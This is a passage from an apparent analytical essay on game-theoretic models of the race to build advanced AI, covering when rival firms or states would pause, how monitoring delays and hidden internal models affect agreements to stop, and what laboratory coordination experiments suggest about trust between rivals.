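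In the model, the risk of racing also determines how much speed a state gains by racing. More danger therefore makes it easier to pause together but harder to pause alone, because a rival that takes larger risks is also harder to beat. If racing carries a 5% risk, two equal states pause together once C is above 1.2, and one pauses alone once C is above 1.7. At a 30% risk, these thresholds are 0.3 and 3.1.

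A leading firm may also have no interest in an agreement to pause. In the two-player game of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, suppose one side has a 70% chance of winning if both build, and doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good. If the risk of doom is below about 4%, that side would rather race than have both sides pause, even if somebody else enforced the pause. The other side would prefer the pause at any level of risk.

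### When a laggard gambles

Stafford and colleagues find that a laggard may be more dangerous than a close rival. In their model, two states learn about a technology over time, and each can deploy it early or wait to understand it better. At a given level of understanding, a state is more likely to cause a disaster the more it tries to get out of the technology. A disaster is worth −1 to each state, a win is worth 0, and a loss is worth −e, where e is the enmity between them.

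In one example, a laggard that deploys the best system it can build has an 11% chance of causing a disaster if nobody else wins first. If it had caught up with the leader, it could have deployed an equally powerful system with a 1% chance of disaster. Catching up can therefore make the race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that this happens when the rivals are highly adversarial and the laggard is fairly capable. If the rivals are less hostile, or the laggard is too weak to have much chance of winning, the laggard waits, and catching up increases the danger. People may behave this way too. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more readily.

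In Fudenberg and Koh's models of firms, a follower is harmless while it stays behind. For Stafford and colleagues, the danger comes from using a technology without understanding it, so someone else's better understanding matters very little. Which view is right probably depends on how much a follower learns from the leader. A firm that copies a rival's safety tests along with its product is repeating a known step, but it may not be if it copies only the product.

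Stafford and colleagues also find that safer technology can lead to more disasters. In an example with low enmity, both states hold back their most powerful versions if deploying one carries a risk above about 20%. Below about 17%, both deploy the most powerful version they have at every stage. Safety work that lowered the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. The same can happen in the table of two firms. At d = 0.4, both firms can stop and face no danger, but at d = 0.3, racing becomes dominant and they face a 30% chance of disaster. Safety work reduces the overall risk only if it more than offsets the extra risks people take because of it.

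### Whose losses a firm counts

If its rival will race anyway, a firm faces the same risk of a shared disaster whether it races or stops, so that risk doesn't affect its choice. The risk of a disaster that ruins only the firm that caused it does give a firm a reason to stop, because by stopping it is sure to avoid ruin and also gains if its rival is ruined.

Suppose that each racing firm has a separate chance of ruin. If one firm is ruined, the other earns 1 if it stopped and 1.5 if it raced. With the other payoffs as before, a firm now stops against a racing rival once the chance of ruin is above about 42%. The threshold against a rival that stops is still one third, so the firms have to coordinate only when the chance of ruin is between 33% and 42%.

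Stafford and colleagues give an example of a loss that fell mainly on the side taking the risk. During the Second World War, the American military modernised its aircraft quickly, and accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people. When the researchers change their model so that a disaster harms only the state that causes it, neither state has a reason to deploy early just to stop its rival from acting recklessly. Both states still have a reason to take risks to win the prize, and the model's main results still hold.

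Even a shared disaster may mostly harm people outside the industry. A firm that counts only its own profits can't lose more than it is worth, however many people a disaster kills. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to keep to a safe pace if they counted any of society's losses as well.

The table shows how much easier. Let h be the further loss that a firm counts in a disaster, in units of what it earns if both firms stop. A firm that races alone then expects (1 − d) × 1.5 − d × h, which is less than 1 when d is above

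0.5 / (1.5 + h).

The threshold risk is one third when h is zero, 20% when h is 1, about 4% when h is 10, and 0.5% when h is 100. At a 10% risk, two firms that care only about profit would race. If both set h at 10, they have a coordination problem, and each should stop if it thinks the other is at least 45% likely to stop.

But even a firm that cares about everybody on earth does best to race if its rival races and a second racer adds no danger, because h then cancels as well. Such a firm would also have to count the good that its technology does for other people, which could favor racing.

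### The number of firms

Competition affects how much each firm has to lose. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, if a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, the industry as a whole devotes more of it to speed, and AGI is more likely to bring doom when it arrives.

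In the model, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI if the market is smaller than a critical size. In a larger market, they expect AGI to leave them worse off, but they race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda, quoted by the University of Chicago's school of public policy (UChicago Harris, 2026), explains that a firm may as well try to win because the other firms are racing and a catastrophe would reach it even if it had left the market. Tan found the same cancellation effect for two countries, but in this model the size of the market determines whether firms pursue something they expect to regret.

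Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of doom reverses when the number of firms passes the critical size. UChicago Harris says that extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each can do more safety work alongside its research. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a concentrated industry. The researchers see a case for policies that reduce the number of competitors and support those that remain. They also think a cautious public project could make private firms more careful, so an extra developer doesn't necessarily make the race worse.

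Reducing the number of firms wouldn't remove the danger, though. Even the monopolist in Fudenberg and Koh's race ran a 53% risk of disaster.

Enmity matters more as firms multiply. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the race of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which a rival's safe win is worth 1 − e. If S is the chance that the winner's AI is safe, each of n equally placed firms expects

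S × [1 − e(n − 1)/n].

The term in brackets is what a firm stands to lose in a disaster. If e is 1, this loss falls from 0.5 with two firms to 0.2 with five. If e is 0.2, the loss falls only from 0.9 to 0.84. So when the losers of a race still do well, a firm has almost as much reason to avoid disaster in an industry with many firms as in one with few.

In the three-player version of the model by Stafford and colleagues, one leader with two laggards is the safest arrangement when enmity is fairly low or the laggards' technology works badly. A three-way tie is safest when enmity is high and even the weaker technology works well. Between these cases, two leaders and one laggard can be safest.

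Coordination also requires each firm to be more reliable when there are more firms. At d = 0.4, a firm with one rival should stop if it is at least 78% sure that the rival will. Suppose instead that it has four rivals, any one of which could spoil the result, and that the payoffs are otherwise the same. If each rival independently has a 90% chance of stopping, the chance that all four stop is only 66%. To reach 78%, each rival would need about a 94% chance of stopping.

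### Firms that disagree about the risk

Two firms can assess the same technology and put different numbers in the table. Suppose one believes d is 0.2 and the other believes it is 0.4.

The first firm thinks racing is its best choice whatever the second does, so it races. The second would stop if the first did, but it can infer that the first won't. It expects 0.36 from stopping alone and 0.72 from racing, so it races too. Both would prefer to stop together, since the first expects only 0.96 from the race and the second only 0.72. The first firm's optimism is enough to remove the equilibrium in which both stop, and the more pessimistic second firm can't restore it by promising to stop.

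The pessimist might try to persuade the optimist that the danger is greater, but any firm has a reason to exaggerate the danger, because it gains when its rival stops even if it plans to keep racing. The pessimist could instead pay the optimist to stop. With a payment of 0.25, the optimist would get 1.25 by stopping alongside its rival and 1.2 by racing. The pessimist would be left with 0.75, slightly more than the 0.72 it expects from the race. Both would then want to stop if the other did. But such payments would also give every firm a reason to pretend to be an optimist.

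A larger industry is more likely to include an optimist. If each firm has an independent 20% chance of estimating the risk at below one third, the chance that at least one firm does so is 36% with two firms and 67% with five. The pace of the race then depends on the least worried firm, even if most firms are right to be afraid.

The people who run AI companies speak about the risk differently. Amodei and Musk have given figures, but according to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Sam Altman has said only that the probability of doom is "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that it is "definitely non-zero" and probably not negligible. These remarks are too vague to show how far apart the four men are. But somebody who thought the probability was 2% would want to stop alongside a rival only if they considered doom more than 49 times as bad as winning is good, while for somebody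 who thought it was 10%, the threshold would be 9 times.

### What would show which game it is

Accident records could help show whether a second racer adds danger. If serious accidents happen mainly when the first firm reaches a new level of capability, the danger comes from advancing the frontier. If they happen again as each later firm reaches that level, every racer adds danger. These records would have to consist of smaller accidents and near misses, because nobody can count disasters that end the industry, but small accidents may not have the same causes as large ones.

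Sales figures can help estimate the profits. A firm's revenue after its own releases shows what it gains by advancing, and its revenue after a rival's releases shows what it loses by falling behind. If two firms that advance together earn no more than they did before, they would never both prefer racing to stopping, even if the risk were very low.

Learning what firms believe would require privately asking their decision-makers how likely disaster is if their firm stops and its rival continues, and how likely it is if both continue. The difference between these two probabilities determines whether a firm can do any good by stopping alone, and it can't be worked out from a single estimate of how likely AI is to end in catastrophe.

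A firm shows how much it cares about other people's losses mainly by what it gives up. If it turns down profitable sales because of a danger to others that it could safely ignore, it is taking some of those losses into account.

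## Whether a firm can see and believe that its rival will stop

In the race where stopping is permanent, the frontier never passes the ceiling, provided each firm sees at once when the other stops and knows the other is rational. Both conditions are hard to meet. A firm that stops developing goes on selling what it has already built, so its rival may not notice for months that it has stopped. The rival might also never stop, whatever the other firm did.

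### When news of a stop arrives late

Fudenberg and Koh drop the assumption of instant observation. In their model, a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. The news arrives at a detection rate ω, so the average delay is 1/ω. If time is measured in years, a rate of 12 means an average delay of one month. The news is always true, but the firm doesn't learn when its rival stopped. Until the news arrives, the firm can't tell whether its rival is still racing or stopped last week.

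The firm that stops first pays for the delay. Its own technology stands still while its rival's advances, so its profit falls at rate β, and the danger continues because the frontier is still moving. Once the rival hears the news, it stops too. From then on the first firm's profit is constant and safe, and each unit of it is worth 1/r. Stopping first against a rival that races until it hears is therefore worth

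(1 + ω/r) / (r + λ + β + ω)

per unit of current profit. The rival's payoff from stopping second follows the same formula with −α in place of β, because its profit grows while it races against a firm that has stopped.

The table uses the earlier example, in which α is 0.5, β is 0.25, r is 0.1 and the hazard rate λ is constant at 1 per year. In that example, the ceiling is zero, and each firm gets 10 if both stop at the start and 1.18 if both race forever.

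| Average delay | Stopping first | Stopping second |
|---|---|---|
| The news never comes | 0.74 | 1.67 |
| 15 years | 1.18 | 2.50 |
| 2 years | 3.24 | 5.45 |
| 1 year | 4.68 | 6.88 |
| 1 month | 9.06 | 9.60 |
| None | 10 | 10 |

Stopping first is worth exactly as much as racing for ever when the detection rate is

ω̄ = rα / (λ − α + β),

which is 1/15 here, or an average delay of 15 years. If news travels more slowly than that, racing for ever is an equilibrium. A firm that expects its rival to race until it hears something would lose by stopping. Another equilibrium survives at these slow speeds, in which both firms stop at the same agreed moment. Each then expects the other to have stopped already, so racing on would only prolong the danger.

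A firm would stop first even when its rival might take more than a decade to notice, because it has very little to lose. At a hazard rate of 1 a year, racing is worth only 1.18 to the firm, and stopping beside a rival that never notices is worth 0.74. The rival has only about a 6% chance of noticing before a disaster, but the safe future that could follow is worth close to 10, so even this small chance makes up the difference.

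This also means ω̄ is a poor guide to how much monitoring society needs. At a delay of 15 years, a firm is just willing to stop first, but about 94% of the time disaster comes before the rival finds out.

The formula for ω̄ implies that firms can tolerate slower news when the technology is more dangerous, because racing then loses more of its value than stopping does. The longest tolerable average delay is 7 years at a hazard rate of 0.6 and 35 years at a hazard rate of 2. Firms can also tolerate slower news when erosion is stronger, because two firms that race for ever keep taking profit from each other, while a firm that stops first suffers only until its rival finds out. Impatience makes a firm less willing to stop first, because it would give up profit now for safety that arrives later. The discount rate had no effect on when a firm would stop against a rival that had already stopped.

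### Holding out to be second

Once detection is faster than ω̄, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium in this example, but each firm would still rather stop second. With an average delay of a month, stopping second is worth 9.60 and stopping first is worth 9.06. The race therefore becomes a war of attrition, in which both firms lose by continuing and each hopes that the other will stop first.

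Fudenberg and Koh show that fast detection shortens the time a firm will hold out for its rival to stop first. The firm that stops second gains only the extra progress it makes before it learns that its rival has stopped. With a one-month delay that gain is 0.54, and it shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay. However good the monitoring is, each firm loses value at a rate of about 7.5 a year while both race on, compared with stopping together. With a one-month delay, less than a month of joint racing therefore uses up the whole gain from stopping second. Halving the delay would roughly halve both the gain and the time it is worth holding out.

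This is why the frontier overshoots the ceiling by an amount of order 1/ω. For fast enough detection, the paper gives an upper limit on the average overshoot that holds in every equilibrium. With the example's numbers, the limit applies only if the average delay is less than about 20 days. The limit is about five months of racing when the average delay is a week, and about 15 days when it is a day. The proof uses loose bounds at each step, so the actual overshoot may be much smaller. At a hazard rate of 1 a year, five months of racing would carry about a one-in-three chance of disaster, and 15 days about 4%.

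### A rival that may never stop

So far each firm has known that the other would stop once stopping was in its interest. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm might instead be a type that never stops. They call this type "crazy", but a rational firm that thought the danger was small would behave the same way. A firm's trust, ℓ, is the odds it gives that its rival is willing to stop. If it thinks there is a 20% chance of this, its trust is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25.

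If the average delay is two years, ω is 0.5. A firm that stops first then gets 3.24 if its rival is willing to follow and 0.74 if it isn't. If both race, the firm gets 1.18 in either case. Stopping first therefore gains it 2.07 if the rival is willing to follow and loses it 0.44 otherwise, so it should stop first only if it puts the odds that its rival is willing at 0.44/2.07, or 0.21, or higher, which is a probability of about 17%.

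The firms could also plan to stop together at a known moment. A willing firm then faces a different temptation, to keep racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped. If the rival is willing, it has already stopped, and joining it is worth 10, while waiting for proof is worth only 5.45 because the danger continues in the meantime. If the rival never stops, the firm loses 0.44 by stopping instead of waiting. Stopping on time is therefore better if the firm believes there is at least about a 9% chance that its rival is willing, which corresponds to odds of 0.44/4.55.

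In general, write R for the payoff when both race for ever, N for stopping beside a rival that never stops, F for stopping first and W for waiting for proof. The two thresholds are:

To stop first: ℓ ≥ (R − N) / (F − R)

To stop together: ℓ ≥ (R − N) / (1/r − W)

With a delay of two years, if each firm thinks there is less than a 9% chance that its rival is willing to stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster because neither firm ever stops. Between 9% and 17%, the firms might expect either of two equilibria. In one, all willing firms stop at once. In the other, no firm stops, because each would join a stop but wouldn't begin one.

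Above 17%, racing for ever is no longer an equilibrium, since a willing firm would gain by stopping first. Two willing firms could still both hold out for ever, but the chance of this is at most the square of the threshold divided by their trust, with both measured as odds. If each gives its rival an even chance of being willing, so that ℓ is 1, the limit is about 4%. With a 25% chance, it is 40%.

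The square arises because the two firms decide separately. If a willing firm were very likely to hold out for ever, its rival would learn little from seeing it hold out. The rival would still think it reasonably likely that the firm would follow a stop, and so would stop. Both firms can therefore hold out only if neither is too likely to, and the chance that both do is the product of these two limited probabilities.

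These thresholds concern what is best for a firm, and the world can still be very dangerous when they are met. With a constant hazard rate, a single firm that never stops makes disaster certain eventually. If each firm has a 17% chance of being willing to stop, the chance that both are willing is 3%. If each has a 50% chance, it is 25%. Each firm would have to be about 95% likely to stop to reduce the chance of disaster from a firm that never stops to 10%.

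The thresholds are higher in a less dangerous race. With the same two-year delay and a hazard rate of 0.6, a firm must believe its rival is at least about 38% likely to stop if the firm is to stop first, and at least about 45% likely if the two are to stop together.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that the discount rate is above α − β, which would keep the value of a joint race finite even if no disaster ever came. But their figures use a discount rate of 0.1 when α − β is 0.25. This small inconsistency doesn't affect the result, because they also assume that the hazard rate is above α, which is enough to keep all the payoffs finite, and the proof of the three zones never uses the assumption about the discount rate. With a discount rate of 0.3, which meets that assumption, the three zones would remain, but their boundaries at a two-year delay would move up to about 19% and 47%, because a less patient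 firm places less value on a safe future.

### Why faster news can prevent a joint stop

Better monitoring makes it easier for a firm to stop first, because its rival follows sooner. But a firm also loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, which tempts it to break a plan to stop together. The table gives the belief that each way of stopping requires, with the hazard rate back at 1.

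| Average delay | Belief needed to stop together | Belief needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 7% | 30% |
| 2 years | 9% | 17% |
| 1 year | 12% | 11% |
| 6 months | 18% | 8% |
| 1 month | 52% | 5% |

Two firms with a trust of 0.09 each believe there is about an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive on average, they can stop together, because neither would wait that long for proof. If the average delay is between about seven months and 2.3 years, each firm would rather wait for proof than stop together, but stopping first is still too risky, so every equilibrium ends in disaster. Once the average delay falls below about seven months, a firm is willing to stop first.

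Fudenberg and Koh describe transparency as first destroying early stopping and then restoring it. The restored stopping works differently, though. At a trust of 0.09 and a delay of six months, one firm stops and the other follows when it hears. The firms still can't stop simultaneously, because that would take a belief of 18%.

In this example, better monitoring causes this kind of harm only when the firms' beliefs are between about 7% and 12%. Above 12%, as monitoring improves, stopping first becomes worthwhile before the joint stop breaks down. Below about 5%, even the fastest detection can't make stopping worthwhile, because a firm that stopped would too often stop alone. Other numbers would give a different range, so the example shows that better monitoring can do harm but gives little reason to expect that it will.

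### Progress that a rival can't see

A firm that has stopped for good wants its rival to know, and can help by allowing inspections. But when two firms have agreed to pace themselves, a firm that speeds up has good reason to hide it.

AI companies often have internal models that are more capable than the ones they sell. To study this, Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed deployment lag, L, to their model of pacing. A new AI model stays hidden and doesn't affect profits or risk until the firm deploys it, so a firm can race in secret for a time L before its rival sees anything unusual. The rival then starts to race too, but the first firm keeps a permanent lead of L(1 − g), where g is the speed at which safety advances.

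For the example with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2, and a constant hazard rate of 0.9 above the safety threshold, breaking away is worth

0.417 − 0.072 × e^(−2.4L).

With no lag, breaking away is worth 0.345, the same as racing together. With a very long lag, its value approaches 0.417, the value of racing against a rival that paces for ever. Pacing is worth 0.4, so a lag matters once it makes breaking away worth more than that.

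| Deployment lag L | Lasting lead from breaking away | Payoff from breaking away |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.345 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.377 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.395 |
| 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.410 |

Pacing survives up to a lag of about 0.61. With a longer lag, the threat of a renewed race comes too late to deter either firm, and each ends up with 0.345 instead of 0.4. Each firm would gain from letting the other see its internal models if the other did the same. Placing outside evaluators inside the companies is one way to do this.

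Racing above the threshold for 0.61 units of time carries a 42% chance of disaster. That risk gives a better sense of scale than the 0.61 itself, which can't be read as a number of months. A unit of time in this example is probably much longer than a year, because a discount rate of 3 a year would mean that the firm valued profits a year away at a twentieth of today's.

The tolerable lag rises steeply with the hazard rate. It is zero at a hazard rate of 0.5, where pacing becomes possible, about 0.2 at 0.7, and about 0.87 at 0.95. At a hazard rate of 1 or more, pacing can hold at any lag, because a firm loses by racing even if its rival never finds out and keeps pacing forever. Hidden progress therefore undermines pacing mainly at moderate risk. However, both firms racing is also an equilibrium at every lag and every level of risk.

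Fudenberg and Koh look for Nash equilibria here, a looser test than in the earlier results, since a firm's plan need not be a best response in every position that might arise later. This makes the negative result stronger, because if no Nash equilibrium sustains pacing, no stricter kind of equilibrium can.

The model also assumes that a hidden system is harmless until the firm deploys it. If a system could cause a disaster while still inside the company, a firm that raced in secret would face the danger before it earned anything from its progress, which would probably make racing in secret less tempting. But the rival would also face the danger without knowing it.

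### Knowing how capable the rival is

Monitoring that shows whether a firm is still developing may also show how far it has got. That knowledge could make the race more dangerous, as it usually does in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model when enmity is high. But in that model the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this for two states that face the same choice between safety and speed. The state with the higher score (its capability minus its level of safety) is more likely to win but not certain to. How much more likely depends on the decisiveness of the race, m. A lead of 0.1 in score gives a 73% chance of winning when m is 10 and a 55% chance when m is 2.

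Suppose that capabilities are public and that losing is as bad as a disaster. Two equally capable states then each choose a safety level of 2/m, or full safety if that comes to more than 1. Solving the model for unequal states as well gives these chances of disaster:

| Decisiveness, m | Equal capability | 0.5 apart | 1.2 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 58% | 4% |
| 2 | 0% | 8% | 7% |

In the decisive race, two states that learn they are level abandon nearly all their precautions, because a small gain in performance would probably decide the winner. If they learn that they are far apart, the leader can take full precautions, and the laggard has little chance of winning. When luck plays a larger part, taking fewer precautions improves a state's chances less, and two level states take full precautions.

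So public information can raise or lower the risk, depending on what it reveals. Emery-Xu and colleagues weigh the two effects across all the capabilities that states might have, and find that public information is riskier than private information only when the race is highly decisive. They expect a race to be more decisive when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and less decisive when researchers must search widely for an idea that works. If AI advances mainly by putting more computing power into known methods, it may be closer to the decisive case, where it is more dangerous for near-equals to know that they are close.

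They also find that a race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's precautions matter compared with the winner's. Each state can then leave some of the safety work to the other.

Not knowing how far a rival has got can also do harm. According to the paper, the Manhattan Project put development ahead of safety partly because the American government didn't know how close Germany was to an atomic bomb. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. Soviet scientists working on biological weapons likewise said that fear of the United States catching up had led them to put performance first.

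None of this contradicts the case for letting firms see each other stop. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, one state always builds the technology, and each state chooses its level of safety once. Information can help a state judge how close the contest is, but it can't help the two states call it off, because neither can choose to stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn whether their own restraint will end the race. A firm in a coordination problem needs to know what its rival is doing, not how good its rival's models are.

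### What monitoring would have to reveal, and how soon

This suggests that an inspector should report as little as the agreement requires. The inspector would say only whether development has ended, in the case of a permanent stop, or whether a company's best internal model is above the agreed level, in the case of pacing. If the inspector also reported that a company was well below the level or had almost reached it, its rival would learn how close the contest is, which could be dangerous if the race resumed.

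Product releases are a bad substitute for such reports. A firm that has stopped may keep releasing models it finished earlier, and one that is racing may release nothing for a while. In the deployment model, until the lag has passed, a firm that has broken away looks the same as one that is pacing. To shorten the lag, an inspector has to see work that the firm hasn't yet finished or sold.

A permanent stop has to be confirmed only once, but a company that has paused can resume at any time, so somebody has to keep watching it. A company can show its rival a particular model, but it is much harder to show that it isn't training another one in secret.

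Fudenberg and Koh assume that news of a stop is always true, but a company that meant to keep racing could gain by pretending to have stopped. If the firm's only alternative is to race for ever, the report must be at least 5% likely to be true at a hazard rate of 1, the same threshold as before, and at least 19% likely at a hazard rate of 0.6. A firm might therefore reasonably act on a rather unreliable report. But if the report is false, the danger continues and the firm that really stopped has given up its place in the race.

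How quickly a firm must learn that its rival has stopped depends on whether the aim is to make firms willing to stop or to keep people safe. At a hazard rate of 1, a firm will stop first if it is sure that its rival is willing and the average delay is under 15 years. The chance that a disaster comes before the rival hears is λ/(λ + ω), which is 50% for an average delay of a year, about 8% for a month and about 2% for a week. To bring the chance below 1%, the average delay would have to be less than four days. A slower technology would allow a little more time. If profits grow at 0.5 a year, firms won't want to stop until the hazard rate has passed 0.5, and at that rate the average delay would still have to be less than about a week.

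An inspector can't observe what a firm would do if its rival stopped, because the rival hasn't stopped yet. Even with instant detection, at a hazard rate of 1, a firm will stop first only if it thinks there is at least a 5% chance that its rival is willing to stop too. At a hazard rate of 0.6, that minimum rises to 13%.

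## How people play such games in experiments

When a firm wants to stop only if its rival does, both firms stopping is an equilibrium and so is both racing. The payoffs determine how sure a firm must be that its rival will stop for stopping to be the better choice, but they don't determine how sure people actually are. Researchers have studied people's confidence in each other by paying them to play coordination games, games in which the players risk a shared disaster, and a simple AI race.

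### Large groups and pairs

The best-known of these experiments is in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). Students in groups of 14 to 16 each chose an effort level from 1 to 7 without talking to one another. The lowest effort in the group limited what everyone produced, so any effort above that level was wasted.

The payoffs and results appear in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991). Each student earned $1.30 a round if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned $0.10. The game is a stag hunt with seven choices, in which one person can spoil the result for everybody, just as one firm can in a technology race.

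| Who played | What they chose |
|---|---|
| 14 to 16 people | 72% reached the lowest effort within ten rounds |
| The same people, when effort cost nothing | 84% chose the highest effort at once, 96% by the fifth round |
| The same people, when effort was costly again | 84% reached the lowest effort within five rounds |
| Pairs that stayed together | 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds |
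| Pairs that changed every round | Efforts drifted without a clear trend |

The students understood the game, since nearly all of them chose 7 when there was no risk. They gave up on high effort when they had to rely on everybody else. Someone choosing between 7 and 1 should choose 7 only if there is at least a 50% chance that all the others will. A single partner therefore has to be at least 50% likely to choose 7, but if there are 14 others who decide independently, each has to be about 95% likely to.

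Another advantage of staying in the same pair is that one person can choose 7 for a few rounds, at a small cost, to encourage the other to follow. Crawford thinks people tried to influence each other's later choices only in these fixed pairs, and that elsewhere they used past rounds mainly to guess what the others would do next.

The same economists ran a version in which pay depended on the group's median effort, so one cautious person couldn't lower everyone's pay. Groups of nine almost always settled on the median effort of their first round, whatever it was.

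### What the payoffs predict

Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, combined the data from eight experiments on two-player stag hunts, in which choosing stag corresponds to stopping. The 970 participants changed partners between rounds and couldn't communicate. The table gives some of the results, starting with the payoffs that required the least trust. "Belief needed" is how sure a player must be that their partner will choose stag before stag is the better choice.

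| Belief needed | People | Chose stag in round 1 | Chose stag in round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 96 | 91% | 96% |
| 50% | 90 | 69% | 90% |
| 69% | 90 | 73% | 53% |
| 80% | 128 | 72% | 55% |
| 80%, with larger losses from a mismatch | 80 | 41% | 13% |
| 88% | 40 | 52% | 0% |

People choose stag less often when they need to be surer that their partner will choose it too, and this difference grows with experience. When stag is the better choice only if they are at least 88% sure of that, about half choose it at first, but nobody does by the eighth round.

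On the same scale, the payoffs for two firms facing a 40% risk of disaster in the one-shot table are almost the same as those for the people in the fourth row. If each firm stopped as often as those people chose stag in round 8, both would stop only about 30% of the time. At a 60% risk, a firm needs to believe its rival is at least 38% likely to stop for stopping to be worthwhile. That threshold is close to the one in the first row, where nearly everybody chose stag. So high risk probably leads people to stop together, but it has to be well above the level at which the coordination problem begins.

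Groups can behave very differently even with the same payoffs. In the fourth row, people played in sessions of eight. By round 8, all eight chose stag in at least one session, but only two did in another. Dal Bó and colleagues also found that risk dominance alone poorly predicts what people choose. Everyone in some groups chose stag even though hare was risk-dominant.

Some of the experiments paid people in lottery tickets, which was meant to remove the effect of any dislike of risk. This made no consistent difference, so people seem to avoid stag mainly because they are unsure of each other. In the economists' own new experiment, people played sixteen stag hunts at once. When choosing stag required moderate confidence that the other player would choose it too, fewer people chose it than in the other experiments, although the games were of the same kind.

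The size of the payoffs can affect whether people cooperate, even when cooperating requires the same confidence in the partner. In *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games*, Battalio, Samuelson and van Huyck (2001) had 192 people play one of three stag hunts for 75 rounds. In all three, stag had the higher expected payoff only if the partner was more than 80% likely to choose it too. Relative to what both players gained by choosing stag, a wrong guess about the partner lost ten times as much money in one game as in another. By round 8, 31% chose stag in the game with the larger relative loss, compared with 55% in the other. Raising the stakes therefore doesn't necessarily make people cooperate.

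*Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* suggests a different reason for this result. It reports three further stag hunts in which how much a player lost by choosing wrongly made no difference as long as the relative riskiness of the two actions stayed the same. Changing the relative riskiness, measured by how widely each action's payoff varies, had a sharp effect.

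These results are harder to apply to a race because hare pays a fairly steady amount in the laboratory, while a firm that races at d = 0.4 has a 40% chance of getting nothing. People who dislike risk might therefore be more willing to stop in a race than to choose stag in the laboratory.

### A disaster that everybody shares

In an experiment published in 2008, the biologist Manfred Milinski and his colleagues gave €40 to each student in a group of six. In each of ten rounds, every student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account and could see what the others paid. If the account reached €120, the students kept whatever money they had left. Otherwise, they all risked losing it.

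An equal share of the target was €20 each. The table compares paying that share with paying nothing when nobody else pays either:

| Chance of losing everything if the group fails | Expected money if all pay €20 | Expected money if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At a 90% risk, the group faces a coordination problem. A student whose €20 would complete the target should contribute it, but a student who expects nothing from the others should keep the money, because nobody can reach €120 alone. Half of the groups reached the target. The others came close but still faced the risk. People responded to the danger much as the theory of racing firms would suggest.

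These students knew how much they had to pay. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg asked what happens when people don't know the threshold. In a ten-player example of their reasoning, each player loses €30 in a disaster unless the group contributes 150 units, which cost €1 each. If the others have contributed 135 units, the last player can pay €15 to avoid losing €30. Everybody paying and nobody paying are both equilibria, as in any coordination problem.

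Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 units, with every level equally likely. Within that range, each extra unit lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.30 to the player who contributes the unit and €3 to the whole group, but the unit costs the player €1. Each player does better by holding back, so the group is in a prisoner's dilemma. The game becomes a coordination problem again only if the possible range is less than 30 units wide, because each unit is then worth more than €1 to its contributor.

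In Barrett and Dannenberg's 2012 experiment, groups that knew the threshold usually avoided the disaster, even when they didn't know how bad it would be. When groups were uncertain where the threshold was, cooperation collapsed. Barrett and Dannenberg later narrowed this uncertainty step by step and found that behaviour changed sharply around the point where, in theory, the game changes.

This is the closest tested parallel to the race between firms, because a hazard rate also describes a threshold whose location nobody knows. If the firms knew the exact level of technology that would cause a disaster, each could stop just below it. If the threshold could be anywhere in a wide range, each further step adds little risk, and a firm will take it when the hazard rate is below its gain from scaling. Better knowledge of where the threshold is could therefore help firms stop, even if their estimate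 of the overall risk stayed the same.

Coordination is harder in a race where the danger depends on the frontier than in the climate game with an uncertain threshold, because a firm that stops alone doesn't reduce the danger at all. In the climate game, once the group's total is within the range where the threshold might lie, a player can reduce the danger a little by contributing more, even if nobody else does.

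### People in an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 340 people recruited online completed a game in pairs, playing as competing AI companies. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved their company one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round.

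The player who was further ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared it. The winner, but not the loser, then risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the race. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version they played.

The following payoffs assume that each player makes the same choice in every round of an average race, which lasts nine rounds:

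| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Both unsafe | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 |

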